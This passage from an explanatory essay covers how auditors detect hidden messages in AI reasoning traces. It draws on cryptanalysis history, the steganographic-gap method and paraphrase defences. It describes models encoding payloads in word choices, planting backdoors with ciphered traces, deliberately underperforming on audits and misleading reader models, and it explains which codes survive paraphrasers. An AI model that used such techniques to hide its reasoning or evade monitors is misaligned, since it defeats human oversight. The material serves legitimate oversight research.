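Canetti and colleagues mention a simpler approach, in which someone who keeps private records, such as a diary, encrypts several alternative texts with different keys, joins the results and reveals only the key to a harmless one. Hidden disk volumes use a similar idea. TrueCrypt, a disk-encryption program, could create a password-protected encrypted container and, according to its documentation, fill the free space with random data. The user could put a second volume in that space, with its own password. Without that password, the second volume also looked random, so someone who had only the first password could open the container but couldn't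 tell whether it held anything else.

Czeskis, St. Hilaire and colleagues (2008), in *Defeating Encrypted and Deniable File Systems*, looked for evidence of hidden volumes elsewhere on the computer. They tested TrueCrypt 5.1a on Windows Vista, which automatically created shortcuts to recently opened files. Each shortcut recorded the file's name and the serial number of the volume that held it. A customs officer could ask Alice to unlock all her volumes, then compare their serial numbers with those in the shortcuts. A shortcut whose serial number matched none of the unlocked volumes would show that she had used a volume she wasn't disclosing.

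Microsoft Word also saved recovery copies on the ordinary disk and deleted them without wiping the data. The researchers put seven copies of the US Declaration of Independence in a hidden volume, under variants of the name "OverthrowGovernment.doc", and edited them in Word. After closing the volume, they recovered most of the documents in full with a free tool. In another trial, they restarted the computer first and still recovered half. Google Desktop, a search program, had kept earlier versions of a hidden document, and the researchers could find them by searching for any word in the document.

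They did this without breaking the encryption or learning the second password. They considered only an attacker who copies the disk once. Someone with copies from different days could notice changes in space that was supposed to be empty. TrueCrypt 6.0, released that July, added a hidden operating system to reduce such leaks. In *TrueCrypt's Deniable File System*, Schneier (2008), a member of the team, wrote that they could not break the new version but that he wouldn't trust it.

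An auditor can look for evidence of a payload without decoding it. For example, a model might act on an intermediate result that doesn't appear in the readable part of its trace. That would be a reason to investigate, although the model might have calculated the result internally without encoding it in the trace.

A search that finds no hidden content does little to prove that none exists. Czeskis and colleagues note that if secret police demand the password to a hidden volume that Alice never created, she cannot prove that the volume doesn't exist. Similarly, a developer whose model's traces hide nothing cannot prove that they hide nothing, and a suspect in court who really has forgotten a password cannot prove that he forgot it.

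### When only one reading fits

A Caesar cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, so it has only 26 keys. Even so, the letters CREA could be part of "increases" (a shift of zero) or could stand for PERN, as in "supernova" (a shift of 13). If the next letter is S, the two readings become CREAS and PERNF, and only CREAS is plausible English.

The American mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how much text it takes to settle such questions in general. Shapiro, in *A Brief Guide to the Authentication of Cryptanalytic Claims*, explains the calculation. A random letter carries 4.7 bits of information, but a letter of English carries only about 1.17, because the surrounding text makes it partly predictable. The other 3.53 bits are redundancy, and they let a codebreaker reject wrong keys. The length at which only one key should remain is the unicity distance:

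U = H(K) / R

Here H(K) is the number of bits needed to specify the key, and R is the redundancy per letter. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another, which allows 26! keys, or 88.4 bits. Dividing by a redundancy of 3.53 bits per letter gives 25 letters, and a slightly lower estimate of 3.2 bits gives about 28. This agrees with experience, since it is usually easy to find several readings of a 20-letter message, but a 30-letter message nearly always has only one.

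With a one-time pad, each additional letter requires another 4.7 bits of key but provides only 3.53 bits of redundancy. More text therefore never narrows the possible keys to one, so the unicity distance is infinite.

Shapiro recommends accepting a solution only if the ciphertext is longer than the unicity distance by some margin. One formula raises the minimum for simple substitution to about 31 letters, and Shapiro suggests that 50% above the unicity distance might be safer because estimates of redundancy are imprecise.

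A payload in a reasoning trace may consist of the intermediate results of a calculation rather than English text. A wrong key may then turn digits into other digits that look just as plausible. To recognise the right key, the auditor has to know what the results should be, for example by solving the problem himself.

### Ciphers in Shakespeare

In the 1890s Orville Ward Owen, an American doctor, claimed to have found messages from Francis Bacon in Shakespeare's plays. He glued the plays and other works to a thousand-foot strip of canvas, wound it on two large cylinders and joined passages that seemed connected with certain key words. Elizabeth Wells Gallup, who had worked on Owen's theories, thought the printers had hidden messages by mixing typefaces.

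The American cryptologists William and Elizebeth Friedman examined such claims in the 1950s and wrote *The Shakespearean Ciphers Examined*. William had led the team that broke Japan's "Purple" code before Pearl Harbor, according to TIME's *Education: Scrambled Ciphers & Bacon*. *A Demonstrably Valid Cipher* lists several of the Friedmans' tests. The decoded message must make sense, be grammatical and mean something, although it may be false. The key must be unambiguous. Hurley, reviewing the Friedmans' book, adds that two cryptanalysts working independently should reach identical answers, and calls Gallup's results subjective.

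ATTACK and DEFEND are both meaningful, so the tests of meaning don't distinguish them. Both would fail the requirement of independent agreement, because a second analyst who knew only that STIWBN might be encrypted with a one-time pad would have no reason to choose either key.

*A Demonstrably Valid Cipher* also gives an example that passes. The first letters of the 38 chapters of *Hypnerotomachia Poliphili*, a romance printed in Venice in 1499, spell a Latin sentence meaning "Brother Francesco Colonna madly loved Polia". Anyone who reads the initials in order gets the same sentence because there is no key to adjust, and 38 letters are far too many to form a grammatical sentence by chance.

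Another useful check is to apply the same rule to texts that cannot contain the message. Shapiro discusses R. L. Winnick's claim that Shakespeare hid the name of Henry Wriothesley, Earl of Southampton, in his sonnets. Three of their more than 2,100 lines contain enough letters to spell WRIOTHESLEY twice. Winnick found such lines about equally often in sonnets by other poets, which Shapiro considers conclusive evidence against the claim. Winnick still defended it, arguing that the letters were unusually close together and that the three lines had special poetic importance, but he could always have found some such reason after seeing the lines.

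### The chance-match bound

An auditor can put a number on how much freedom his rule allows. Suppose he would have been willing to try up to 2^K rules, so that it takes K bits to specify which one he used. Suppose also that, for any one of these rules, a clean trace has a probability of at most 2^(−M) of giving a result as good as the one he found. M is then the amount of structure he has recovered, in bits. The probability that at least one rule succeeds by chance cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities:

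P(chance match) ≤ 2^K × 2^(−M) = 2^(K−M)

This holds even if the rules resemble one another. For English messages, the unicity distance is the length at which K equals M and the bound reaches one. With fewer letters, the bound is above one, so it does not limit the probability of a chance match.

One of Shapiro's examples shows how quickly K can grow. Harvard professor Elaine Scarry found the name HENRY CONSTABLE in the line "My love my trueth and black disdaind estate" by choosing 14 of its 36 letters and rearranging them. She could do this in 36 × 35 × … × 23 ways, or about 68 bits of choice, while 14 specified letters amount to only 66 bits. Her choice of letters therefore cancels all the evidence from the name, even before counting her choice of line.

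The Bible code fails for the same reason. Its supporters remove the spaces from the Hebrew text of the Torah and look for names in letters at equal intervals. In English, for example, every third letter of GENERALIZATION spells NAZI. *A Typology of Pseudo-Cryptology* (Láng, 2025) describes how the journalist Michael Drosnin found the four Hebrew letters of "Obama" this way, then found words suggesting a presidential election nearby. The Torah has about 300,000 letters. A four-letter name can start at any of them and run forwards or backwards at any interval that fits, which gives about 30 billion sequences (35 bits). If the 22 Hebrew letters were equally common, each sequence would have a 1 in 234,256 chance of spelling the name (18 bits). We would therefore expect the name to appear more than 100,000 times by chance, and Drosnin only had to find one occurrence with suitable words around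 it.

Suppose a model solves a puzzle with 40 yes-or-no intermediate results, none of which appears openly in its trace. The auditor solves the puzzle himself and notices that the model wrote "So" at every step where the answer was yes and "Thus" where it was no. If clean traces use the two words equally often and independently of the answers, the probability of 40 matches under one fixed rule is 2^(−40).

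To find the rule, he was prepared to try 1,024 pairs of words, two ways of assigning each pair to yes and no, and 512 ways of lining up the words with the results. These choices add up to 10 + 1 + 9 = 20 bits. The probability of a chance match is therefore at most 2^(−20), or about one in a million.

This is a false-positive rate, so the auditor still has to combine it with the prior odds. Suppose one trace in 1,000 holds a payload, and his search finds the code in only 1% of those. The likelihood ratio is then at least about 10,500, which raises the probability of a payload from 0.1% to at least 91%.

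If the rule had matched only 35 of the 40 results, the auditor could not have ruled out chance, even though the rule would have been right 87.5% of the time. There are 760,099 patterns with five or fewer mismatches, so a single rule would do at least this well about once in 1.4 million clean traces. But the auditor was prepared to try just over a million rules, so the upper bound on the probability that at least one of them would do this well on a clean trace is 0.72.

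### Trying the rule on a new trace

The auditor can settle the question by fixing his rule and applying it to a trace he didn't use to find it. He no longer has any choice of rule, so K is zero. The probability that the rule matches at least 35 of 40 results in the new trace by chance is about one in 1.4 million, so that score would be strong evidence, though it meant almost nothing in the original trace.

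A new trace also saves him from estimating K, which is hard to do honestly. K has to cover every rule he would have accepted, including those he rejected too quickly to write down. If other people searched the same trace and reported only their successes, K has to cover their attempts too. He must still avoid adjusting the rule after seeing the new trace, since each adjustment is another choice.

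Láng makes a similar point about historical ciphers. Once someone has broken a simple substitution cipher, anyone can verify the key on a different part of the text. Short messages don't allow this check. The Zodiac killer's 340-character cipher went unsolved for decades. A historian of cryptography proposed a solution to the first half, but its key needed nearly 100 symbols for about 170 characters, and other experts rejected it. By Shapiro's figures, such a key uses up to 470 of the 600 bits of redundancy in 170 letters of English. If the solver may also correct misspellings, each correction uses about 12 bits for its position and the new letter, so about 11 corrections would use up the rest. In 2020 David Oranchak and collaborators solved the whole message. Other people checked the solution, and the FBI confirmed it.

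Even on a new trace, the calculation depends on what clean traces look like. If a model tends to alternate between "So" and "Thus", and the answers to the puzzle also tend to alternate, the two will match far more often than independent coin flips would. The auditor can check for this by pairing each trace with the answers to a different puzzle of the same kind, a control like the one Tailor and colleagues used.

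A rule that passes these tests still might not be a code. The model may have learned from ordinary prose to write "Thus" when it eliminates a possibility and "So" when it confirms one. A reader could recover its intermediate results from these words on every new trace, even if the model never used the words to reach its answer.

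## Comparing models that can and cannot use the trace

A pattern in a model's use of "So" and "Thus" could be a private code or a writing habit that any reader could pick up. To tell which, Anwar and colleagues propose giving the trace to the model that wrote it and to a second model that doesn't know the code, then measuring how much the trace helps each answer a question. If the two models are equally capable but the trace helps its writer much more, it contains useful information that the second model can't extract. An auditor can run this test without a set of clean traces and without decoding the trace.

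### Usable information

Encrypting a letter removes none of its information in Shannon's sense, but it makes the letter useless to anyone without the key. Anwar and colleagues therefore measure usable information, which is how much a text improves the decisions of a given class of readers with limited ability. They adapted the idea from a 2020 paper by Xu and colleagues.

The auditor begins by choosing an auditing task, which consists of questions with known answers and a rule for scoring replies. For a given class of readers, let U(X) be the highest average score that any of them can reach from the question X alone, and U(X, Z) the highest they can reach with the trace Z as well. The usable information in the trace is the gain:

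I = U(X, Z) − U(X)

If the score is accuracy and a trace raises it from 50% to 90%, the gain is 0.40. The gain cannot be negative, because a reader can always ignore the trace. A trace in French gives no gain to readers who know only English.

The suspected model acts as the receiver, reading back a trace that it wrote itself. The sentinel is a trusted model of comparable ability that doesn't know the code. The steganographic gap is the difference between their gains, and the normalised gap expresses this difference as a share of the receiver's gain:

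gap = I(receiver) − I(sentinel)

normalised gap = 1 − I(sentinel) / I(receiver)

A normalised gap of zero means that the trace helps both models equally, and a gap of one means that it doesn't help the sentinel at all. If the sentinel gains more than the receiver, the gap is negative.

Anwar and colleagues estimate these quantities by asking both models each question with and without the trace. The prompt tells the models to answer immediately, so they have to rely on the trace instead of reasoning for themselves.

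One experiment adapted Skaf and colleagues' reinforcement learning on coin flips, but the model was told which substitutes to write: "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. Reading its own traces raised this model's accuracy by 52 percentage points. The same traces raised the accuracy of a sentinel, a copy of the model that had learned only "Sun" and "Moon", by 37 points. The normalised gap is 1 − 37/52, or 0.29, so the sentinel could not use 29% of the traces' value to the receiver. For a sentinel trained on the task without any code words, the gap was 0.92, which implies a gain of only about 4 points.

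The number of unfamiliar words does not determine the gap. When the receiver used only "Sun" and "Moon" and the sentinel lacked both, the gap was 0.70. The sentinel with a gap of 0.29 also lacked two code words, but it had one word for heads and one for tails, so it could still read part of every codebook entry.

### Trying the gap on known codes

Anwar and colleagues tested whether the gap grows as a code becomes harder to read. An open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, wrote traces for school mathematics problems, harder multiple-choice questions and coin flips. The same model then read the original trace as the receiver and an altered copy as the sentinel. Each word in the copy had some probability of appearing in Rot13, a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places in the alphabet.

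On the school problems, the original trace raised accuracy from 32% to 91%. A sentinel that read a copy with half the words in Rot13 reached 67%, for a normalised gap of 0.41. With 90% of the words encoded, the copy no longer helped the sentinel, and the gap was one. Rot13 doesn't change digits, so the researchers first had to write the numbers out as words. When they skipped this step, the gap on the mathematical questions never exceeded 0.15, even with every word encoded, because the sentinel could read the answer from the numbers. The receiver didn't have to decode anything, so the experiment tests the measuring scale but not the ability to detect a model's own code.

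In a more realistic test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 2,000 to 6,000 traces written in a cipher that replaces pairs of letters, such as "th" with "gx". The model had to solve programming problems while planting a backdoor, a flaw that only a secret input triggers. The auditing task was to recover the secret input from the trace, and the researchers discarded traces that stated it openly.

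With 5,000 training traces, the receiver recovered 87% of the secrets. Ordinary GPT-4.1 recovered 80%, for a normalised gap of 0.10, but GPT-5, the more advanced model, recovered only 30%, for a gap of 0.65. GPT-5 often returned an empty reply when given the cipher, possibly because of its safety training, and some of its gap reflects these missing answers. GPT-4.1 may have done well partly because the cipher left digits unchanged and many of the secrets were mostly numbers.

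With 6,000 training traces, the normalised gap for GPT-5 rose to 1.00 because GPT-5 recovered none of the secrets. The receiver now recovered only 24% of them, and the plain gap fell from 0.56 to 0.24. The normalised gap can therefore rise even when the receiver recovers less, so an auditor should also look at the receiver's gain.

Another experiment compared two auditing tasks on the same traces. The researchers inserted a sentence such as "I am in evaluation mode" into about half the traces, then encoded the words in Rot13 and left the numbers alone. When every word was encoded, the normalised gap on the multiple-choice questions was about 0.09 for giving the answer and 1 for saying whether the trace mentioned being evaluated. The same trace can therefore be almost fully readable for one auditing task and unreadable for another.

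Longer reasoning by the sentinel reduced the gap. On coin-flip traces that used "Sun" and "Moon", the researchers extended two sentinels' reasoning by repeatedly adding the word "Wait" to their output. The longer the sentinels reasoned, the more often they decoded "Sun" as heads and "Moon" as tails. The gap that an auditor measures therefore depends on how long the sentinel reasons.

### Public codes and private ones

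A model can also use a code that every other model understands. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide each case from its own summary. In the training data, the applicant's nationality determined the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. They rewarded the model for writing positively about Welsh applicants and negatively about English ones, and penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model reached about 90% accuracy, so its summaries carried information about nationality in some form.

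The original model, without this training, served as the sentinel. It predicted the decisions from the summaries just as well, with 88% accuracy, and gained more from them than the receiver did, so the gap was negative. Any capable model can tell that a gloomy summary points to a rejection. When the researchers asked the two models to name the applicant's nationality instead, neither gained anything from the summary.

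Anwar and colleagues conclude that the code was public and so not steganographic under their definition. Their conclusion is consistent, but the case shows that a zero gap is little reassurance to an overseer. The model was discriminating by nationality through the tone of its summaries, and neither auditing task revealed it.

The result was different when the summaries contained planted, arbitrary conventions. One convention put headings in capitals for English applicants and in lower case for Welsh applicants. Another used "employment" for one group and "job" for the other. A model trained on the convention decided every case correctly. A sentinel trained on 1,500 ordinary summaries was 27 to 52 percentage points less accurate across six such conventions. The summaries were in fluent English, so the gap between the two models can reveal codes that leave the text easy to read.

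### Perfectly hidden messages

According to Anwar and colleagues, the gap can reveal even perfectly secure steganography. Cachin's limit, under which no test on the text can detect such a message, applies to a warden who has only the text. This auditor can also run the model that holds the key, so he can have it use the code and score its answers without breaking the code himself.

For example, suppose each trace hides the answer to a yes-or-no question. The model scrambles the answer with a key in its weights and encodes the resulting bit with the coupling described earlier, which leaves the frequencies of "So" and "Thus" unchanged. A reader with the key recovers the bit 90% of the time. If neither model can answer the question unaided, the receiver scores 90% with the trace and the sentinel scores 50%, so the normalised gap is one. Someone guessing would get at least 18 of 20 questions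 right only about once in 5,000 attempts, so 20 questions could give the auditor good evidence of a message that he could never find by counting words.

The argument is sound, but the experiments don't test it. Rot13, code words, letter-pair ciphers and special headings all change the distribution of the text, so an auditor with clean traces could detect each one statistically.

Anwar and colleagues also prove that their measure includes the classical theory as a special case. Suppose the auditing task is to say whether a text holds a message, half the texts hold one, and the receiver can always tell. The sentinel's best accuracy is then (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of texts with and without a message. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of texts. The normalised gap is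 therefore 1 − TV. For the crude code that lowers the probability of "So" from 60% to 50%, TV is 0.1 and the gap is 0.9. For a perfect code, TV is zero and the gap is one.

This proof doesn't give the auditor a practical test, because to mark the answers he would need texts that he already knew to be clean, and he has none. The method avoids this problem only when he chooses a task whose answers he can check another way, such as the final state of a coin.

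### What a zero gap can miss

An auditor who chooses the wrong task will find no gap between the model that can use the trace and the one that cannot. For example, if the audited model openly solves a programming problem but hides the trigger for a backdoor in its trace, the two models will predict the program's output equally well. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge this key shortcoming. They recommend a set of tasks based on specific threats, much as security testers try a list of known attacks, and suggest that later versions might avoid fixed tasks by comparing the two models' outputs on many different prompts.

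Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of auditing tasks, some payload produces no gap on any of them and a positive gap on another task. A longer list still helps, because a payload escapes detection only if it is useless for every task on the list. A harmless watermark that identifies a text's source would also escape detection, since it doesn't help anyone answer questions about the content.

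The auditor can also choose the right task but leave out a necessary fact. Suppose a deployed model sees a random case number, and its payload is either the rule "yes if the number is even, no if it is odd" or the reverse. Without the number, even the receiver gains nothing from decoding the payload, so the gap is zero. When the auditor supplies the number, the receiver can work out the answer and the gap appears. An audit therefore has to reproduce the information a model would have in use, which is difficult when the model can browse the web or notice that someone is testing it.

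A similar failure can occur if a model stores information in a trace and acts on it only later, in a situation the auditing task doesn't cover. Anwar and colleagues regard this as the main security weakness of their method, and their only remedy is the choice of task.

A model that recognised an audit could also answer badly on purpose, which would lower the receiver's gain and close the gap. Anwar and colleagues reply that ignoring the trace would be conspicuous. To avoid notice, the model would have to do about as well as the sentinel, and the auditor can keep the sentinel's identity secret or use several sentinels. But a receiver could read the trace for its plain meaning and ignore its own code. It would then do roughly as well as any sentinel of equal ability, without knowing which one the auditor had chosen. Comparing the receiver's answers with the model's original ones is a better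 safeguard. If the model was right 98% of the time when it wrote the traces and 50% of the time when the auditor handed them back, the auditor has a discrepancy to investigate.

The method also needs a model that relies on its trace. Anwar and colleagues chose tasks on which written reasoning makes a large difference, because a receiver that gains nothing cannot produce a positive gap. Such tasks may become harder to find. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra can complete a greatly expanded set of tasks without any reasoning trace.

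### What a positive gap proves

A positive gap that sampling error doesn't explain shows that the trace holds information that the receiver can use for the task but that the sentinel, as tested, did not use. The gap doesn't show what the information means or whether the receiver intended to hide anything.

A gap can appear only because the sentinel is the weaker reader. Anwar and colleagues prove this with an example that contains no code. The answer is 0 or 1, and the "trace" is the answer plus random noise. A receiver that outputs 1 whenever the trace exceeds one half is right about 69% of the time. A sentinel that cannot compare numbers outputs 1 every time and is right half the time. The receiver gains 0.19 from the trace and the sentinel gains nothing, so the normalised gap is one, the same value as for a perfect code.

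In their view, this result correctly shows that the auditor has chosen an unsuitable sentinel. They advise him to try several sentinels of different abilities, since a gap that persists with very capable ones is stronger evidence of a code. The advice is sensible, but the auditor of a leading model may not have an equally capable model that he trusts. He could use an earlier version of the same model, but the gap will disappear if that version can already read the code.

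There is good evidence that readers differ for ordinary reasons. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) cut off more than 84,000 traces from 12 open models at various points and had two small models finish the problems. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, but its traces ranked 11th for how much they helped the small models. A strong model can leave out steps that it does not need but a weaker reader does. But Kimi-K2-Thinking was third in accuracy, and its traces were the most helpful. Across the 12 models, accuracy and helpfulness had a weak negative correlation of −0.39.

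Even a capable reader may do worse with unfamiliar material. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) describes a penalty when an agent, a model that carries out tasks over many steps, takes over work that a different model began. In tests with Claude models, telling the new model about the change did not eliminate the penalty. The sentinel in the loan experiment had a similar difficulty with summaries that had the code in their headings. These were longer and more hesitant than the summaries it had trained on, and it accepted applicants regardless of their finances. When the researchers asked it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%. About a third of the original 52-point gap had come from the style rather than the code.

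A weak sentinel can also cause an auditor to miss a code. In the Rot13 experiment, the researchers tried a smaller sentinel, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on the school mathematics problems. With a quarter of the words encoded, the trace raised the sentinel's accuracy from 15% to 76%, while the plain trace raised the receiver's from 32% to 90%. The sentinel was still 14 points less accurate, but it had gained slightly more, so the gap was negative and the auditor would have missed the cipher.

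For these reasons, nobody can yet convert a gap into a likelihood ratio. Anwar and colleagues report small sampling errors for each measurement, often about one percentage point, but these describe how precisely they measured a particular pair of models. The false-positive rate is how often clean receivers show a gap of, say, 0.29 with a reasonable sentinel, and the experiments cover too few models to estimate it.

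An auditor concerned with oversight may not need to prove intent. Anwar and colleagues suggest fixing the sentinel as a human overseer, or a model that approximates one. A positive gap would mean that the trace holds decision-relevant information that people cannot get from reading it. An overseer would want to know this whether the cause was a code or reasoning too terse to follow, but the gap would not support an accusation that the model was concealing something.

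### Asking another model to grade the trace

Asking a second model whether a trace makes sense takes much less work. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade each trace from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person could follow the text, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A complete solution in German to a question in English gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. The paper grades only traces with correct answers to difficult problems, on the assumption that a model has to write down its reasoning to solve them.

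As a check, they damaged good traces in known ways. Encoding the text in Rot13 or Base64, or otherwise garbling it, reduced legibility from nearly 100% of the maximum to between 0 and 50%. Removing important steps reduced coverage. When they graded ordinary traces from five models, every model averaged above 95% on both measures.

These scores are evidence against widespread gibberish but provide little evidence about hidden messages, because a trace that solves the problem openly and carries a payload in its choice of "So" or "Thus" should get full marks. Emmons and colleagues state that their method doesn't test models that are trying to evade it. Low coverage is a more useful clue, although the model may have done the missing steps internally. The grade also depends on the grader. Emmons and colleagues note that the grader's own abilities determine which steps it looks for in the trace.

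Grading and the steganographic gap can give opposite results, because the grader judges how the text reads, while the gap depends on what a second model can do with it. A mathematical trace with its words in Rot13 and its numbers intact is barely legible, but a sentinel can still find the answer in it. The sentinel can't use a code placed in the headings of a fluent loan summary.

Google DeepMind now reports legibility scores of this kind for its model Gemini 4 Argon, according to Davies and Bearman. They recommend that all leading developers publish such scores to show whether traces are drifting away from readable language. To find steganography, they suggest rewording the trace and checking whether the model's performance drops, rather than relying on legibility.

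## Rewriting, deleting or replacing parts of the trace

A code has to use choices that make no difference to an ordinary reader. Suppose a model solves a puzzle by writing "So" when an intermediate answer is yes and "Thus" when it is no, then reads those words back later. An auditor can replace each of them with "So" or "Thus" at random and have the model finish the puzzle from the altered trace. The argument reads the same to a person, but those words no longer record the intermediate answers. If the model now fails, it probably depended on the exact wording.

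An auditor can run this test without a set of clean traces and without breaking the code. But he rarely knows which words carry the code, so he usually has another language model paraphrase the whole trace, hoping to destroy the code and nothing else. Most of the difficulties with the test arise because the paraphrase may leave some of the code intact or change something besides the code.

### How much gets past a paraphraser

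In 2023, Roger and Greenblatt proposed having a trusted model paraphrase each part of a trace before the model writing it continued, so that nothing hidden in the wording of one part could reach the next. To measure how much might still get through, they wrote the codes themselves, because models at the time were hard to train to hide their reasoning. In most tests, GPT-4 wrote an answer that hid a random message, the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased it, and a decoder tried to recover the message. Some codes used invented acronyms, the age that the model claimed to be or a choice of opening sentence. Others slightly altered the probabilities of words throughout the answer. Paraphrasing almost always left fewer than 2 bits of hidden information per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text.

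That figure depends on a paraphraser that saw the question and kept only what was relevant to answering it, and on Roger and Greenblatt's assumption that training would penalise answers that looked odd. Without such a penalty, acronyms could carry more information, because a paraphraser may not know whether an acronym is real. The tests covered only general instructions and maths questions. Paraphrasing also made the answers to general instructions worse, reducing by 8% the rate at which a judge preferred them to reference answers.

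The limit is also an average, and it applies only to the schemes Roger and Greenblatt built. By their formula, a 30-bit message that arrives intact 8% of the time and is otherwise scrambled counts as about two bits, so a long message can occasionally get through whole. Choosing among the 18 opening sentences in their earlier experiment takes 4.2 bits, or about 1.4 kilobytes of text at this rate. They concluded that encoded reasoning would be mostly useless under these conditions, which seems fair for the short answers they studied, but a 100-kilobyte trace could still carry 300 bits.

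They expected paraphrasers to struggle with choices they cannot remake themselves. If a trace contains a large prime number, the paraphraser may identify it as a possible code but be unable to produce another large prime. In a program, it may be unable to determine whether two commands can be safely swapped. A more capable paraphraser would handle both cases, but it might also detect a code and preserve it.

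### Retraining a model on paraphrased traces

A paraphraser can rewrite each paragraph while the model is still working, but the interruption may itself lower accuracy. In 2025 Fabien Roger of Anthropic explored this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on MATH, a set of competition problems. Asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, without paraphrasing them, lowered its accuracy by 7%. A drop in accuracy after paraphrasing would therefore have been hard to interpret.

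Roger instead trained new models on paraphrased traces. He collected 10,000 traces in which an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved maths problems correctly. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased them under rules that standardised the style. Roger then trained two copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, which had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, one on the original traces and the other on the paraphrases. Each copy then solved MATH problems, reasoning in the style it had learned.

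If reinforcement learning had taught Claude a code, the base model wouldn't know it. The first copy of the base model could learn the code from the original traces, but the second would see only paraphrases, which shouldn't contain it. If the first copy were more accurate, that would suggest encoded content. In a test with 1,500 samples, the two copies were almost equally accurate. Roger repeated the comparison with four weaker base models, which solved far fewer problems but again did about as well with paraphrases as with originals.

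Paraphrasing the traces piece by piece gave slightly worse results, but this may have nothing to do with a code. These paraphrases varied more in style, and Roger didn't filter them by length. In the main comparison, he had removed paraphrases more than 25% longer or shorter than their originals, about 10% of the total.

Roger also trained one of the weaker models on traces with words deleted at random. Deleting 5% of the words reduced accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% reduced it much more. If the original traces held an easily disrupted code that the paraphrases lacked, we would expect deletion to hurt the originals more, but it hurt both about equally. He considered the result ambiguous, since a model may have trouble learning to write text with missing words.

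Roger trained two other baselines to test whether the traces merely gave a model more room to compute. One left the trace empty, and the other counted from 1 to 3,000 before answering. Both did badly, and counting was no better than answering directly.

In a later discussion, Roger estimated how much encoded reasoning the test could have missed. After reading the paraphrases, he judged that they broke at least 20% of any link between style and content. If so, encoded content could account for at most five times the accuracy gap between the two copies, or about 7 percentage points, while written reasoning as a whole raised accuracy by more than 50 points. A gap of 5 points in a future model would worry him a great deal, because encoded content could then account for up to 25 points by the same calculation.

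Roger called this a rough sketch, and it has two weaknesses. A bound of 7 points implies a measured gap of about 1.4 points, which sampling error alone could produce with 1,500 samples. The calculation also assumes that accuracy falls in proportion to the damage, which is false for a code with redundancy. In the scheme by Hopper and colleagues, 15 copies of each bit let Bob read it correctly 98% of the time. If a paraphraser randomised a fifth of the copies, he would still be right 95% of the time. Multiplying that loss by five suggests that his accuracy would fall by about 16 points if he lost the code entirely, when it would actually fall by 48.

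The experiment is still good evidence that Claude's mathematical reasoning did not depend mainly on a fragile code. It is weaker evidence about models under pressure to be brief, because Roger allowed Claude plenty of text and it had little need to compress its steps.

### How the test can mislead

Anwar and colleagues argue that each outcome of the retraining test has more than one possible explanation. If the two copies score equally, there may have been no code, or the paraphraser may have left the code intact and both copies learned it. It is also possible that neither copy learned the code, because there were too few examples to teach a base model what Claude had learned through reinforcement learning. If the scores differ, the paraphraser may have removed a code, or it may have dropped real reasoning steps or written in an unfamiliar style that was harder for the base model to learn.

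A paraphraser can also change a code without destroying it. If a model uses numbered lists for 0 and bulleted lists for 1, the paraphraser might turn every numbered list into bullets and every bulleted list into sentences. The second copy could still learn the distinction. Roger tried to prevent this with his style rules and by making the paraphraser's choices partly random.

Anwar and colleagues tested the paraphrasing step on the loan summaries with six planted conventions. Models that had decided every case correctly from the original summaries now had to decide from paraphrases. One paraphraser followed instructions adapted from Roger's, and a more aggressive one was told to disrupt every possible hiding place. Guessing would be correct about 50% of the time.

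| Convention | Accuracy after mild paraphrase | Accuracy after aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive voice | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary or sceptical memo | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

The mild paraphraser completely removed only one convention and left four almost intact. The last two in the table survived both paraphrasers because the signal was in the meaning, which a paraphraser is supposed to preserve. Even where accuracy was 38%, some of the signal may have survived in altered form, because reversing the model's decisions would have made them right 62% of the time, which is better than guessing.

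If these six conventions were typical of real codes, equal scores after mild paraphrasing would be weak evidence against a code. An auditor would see equal scores about two-thirds of the time when a code existed. Even if he always saw them when there was no code, the likelihood ratio would be about 0.67, so the result would reduce the odds of a code by only about a third.

The aggressive paraphraser had the opposite fault. A model that compared the paraphrases with the originals flagged damage to relevant content in 12% to 24% of summaries, depending on the convention. For example, the paraphraser changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly ones and "12 years" to "a decade and a half". Anwar and colleagues also paraphrased summaries that contained no code. A separate model correctly rejected 67% of the applications that deserved rejection before the paraphrase, but only 59% after it. An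 auditor could mistake that drop for the effect of removing a code.

These results show that paraphrasing can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. Anwar and colleagues taught the models simple conventions by example, and a messier code that a model developed on its own might be easier to disrupt. Loan summaries probably offer more ways to hide a signal in the meaning than mathematics does. The experiment tested only whether a signal survived the paraphraser and did not retrain a base model.

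In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) rewarded Qwen3-235B for answering correctly while misleading a base model that read its trace. Qwen3-235B learned on its own to state the right answer early, write "wait" or "however", and then argue for a wrong one. It went back to its first answer at the end, while the base model followed the argument to the wrong answer. A faithful paraphrase would keep both the first answer and the change of mind, so paraphrasing probably wouldn't stop this trick.

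Zhou and May (2026) found in *Conceptual Steganography* that some patterns in a trace survive ordinary paraphrasing but largely fail to survive a paraphraser that takes the encoding method into account.

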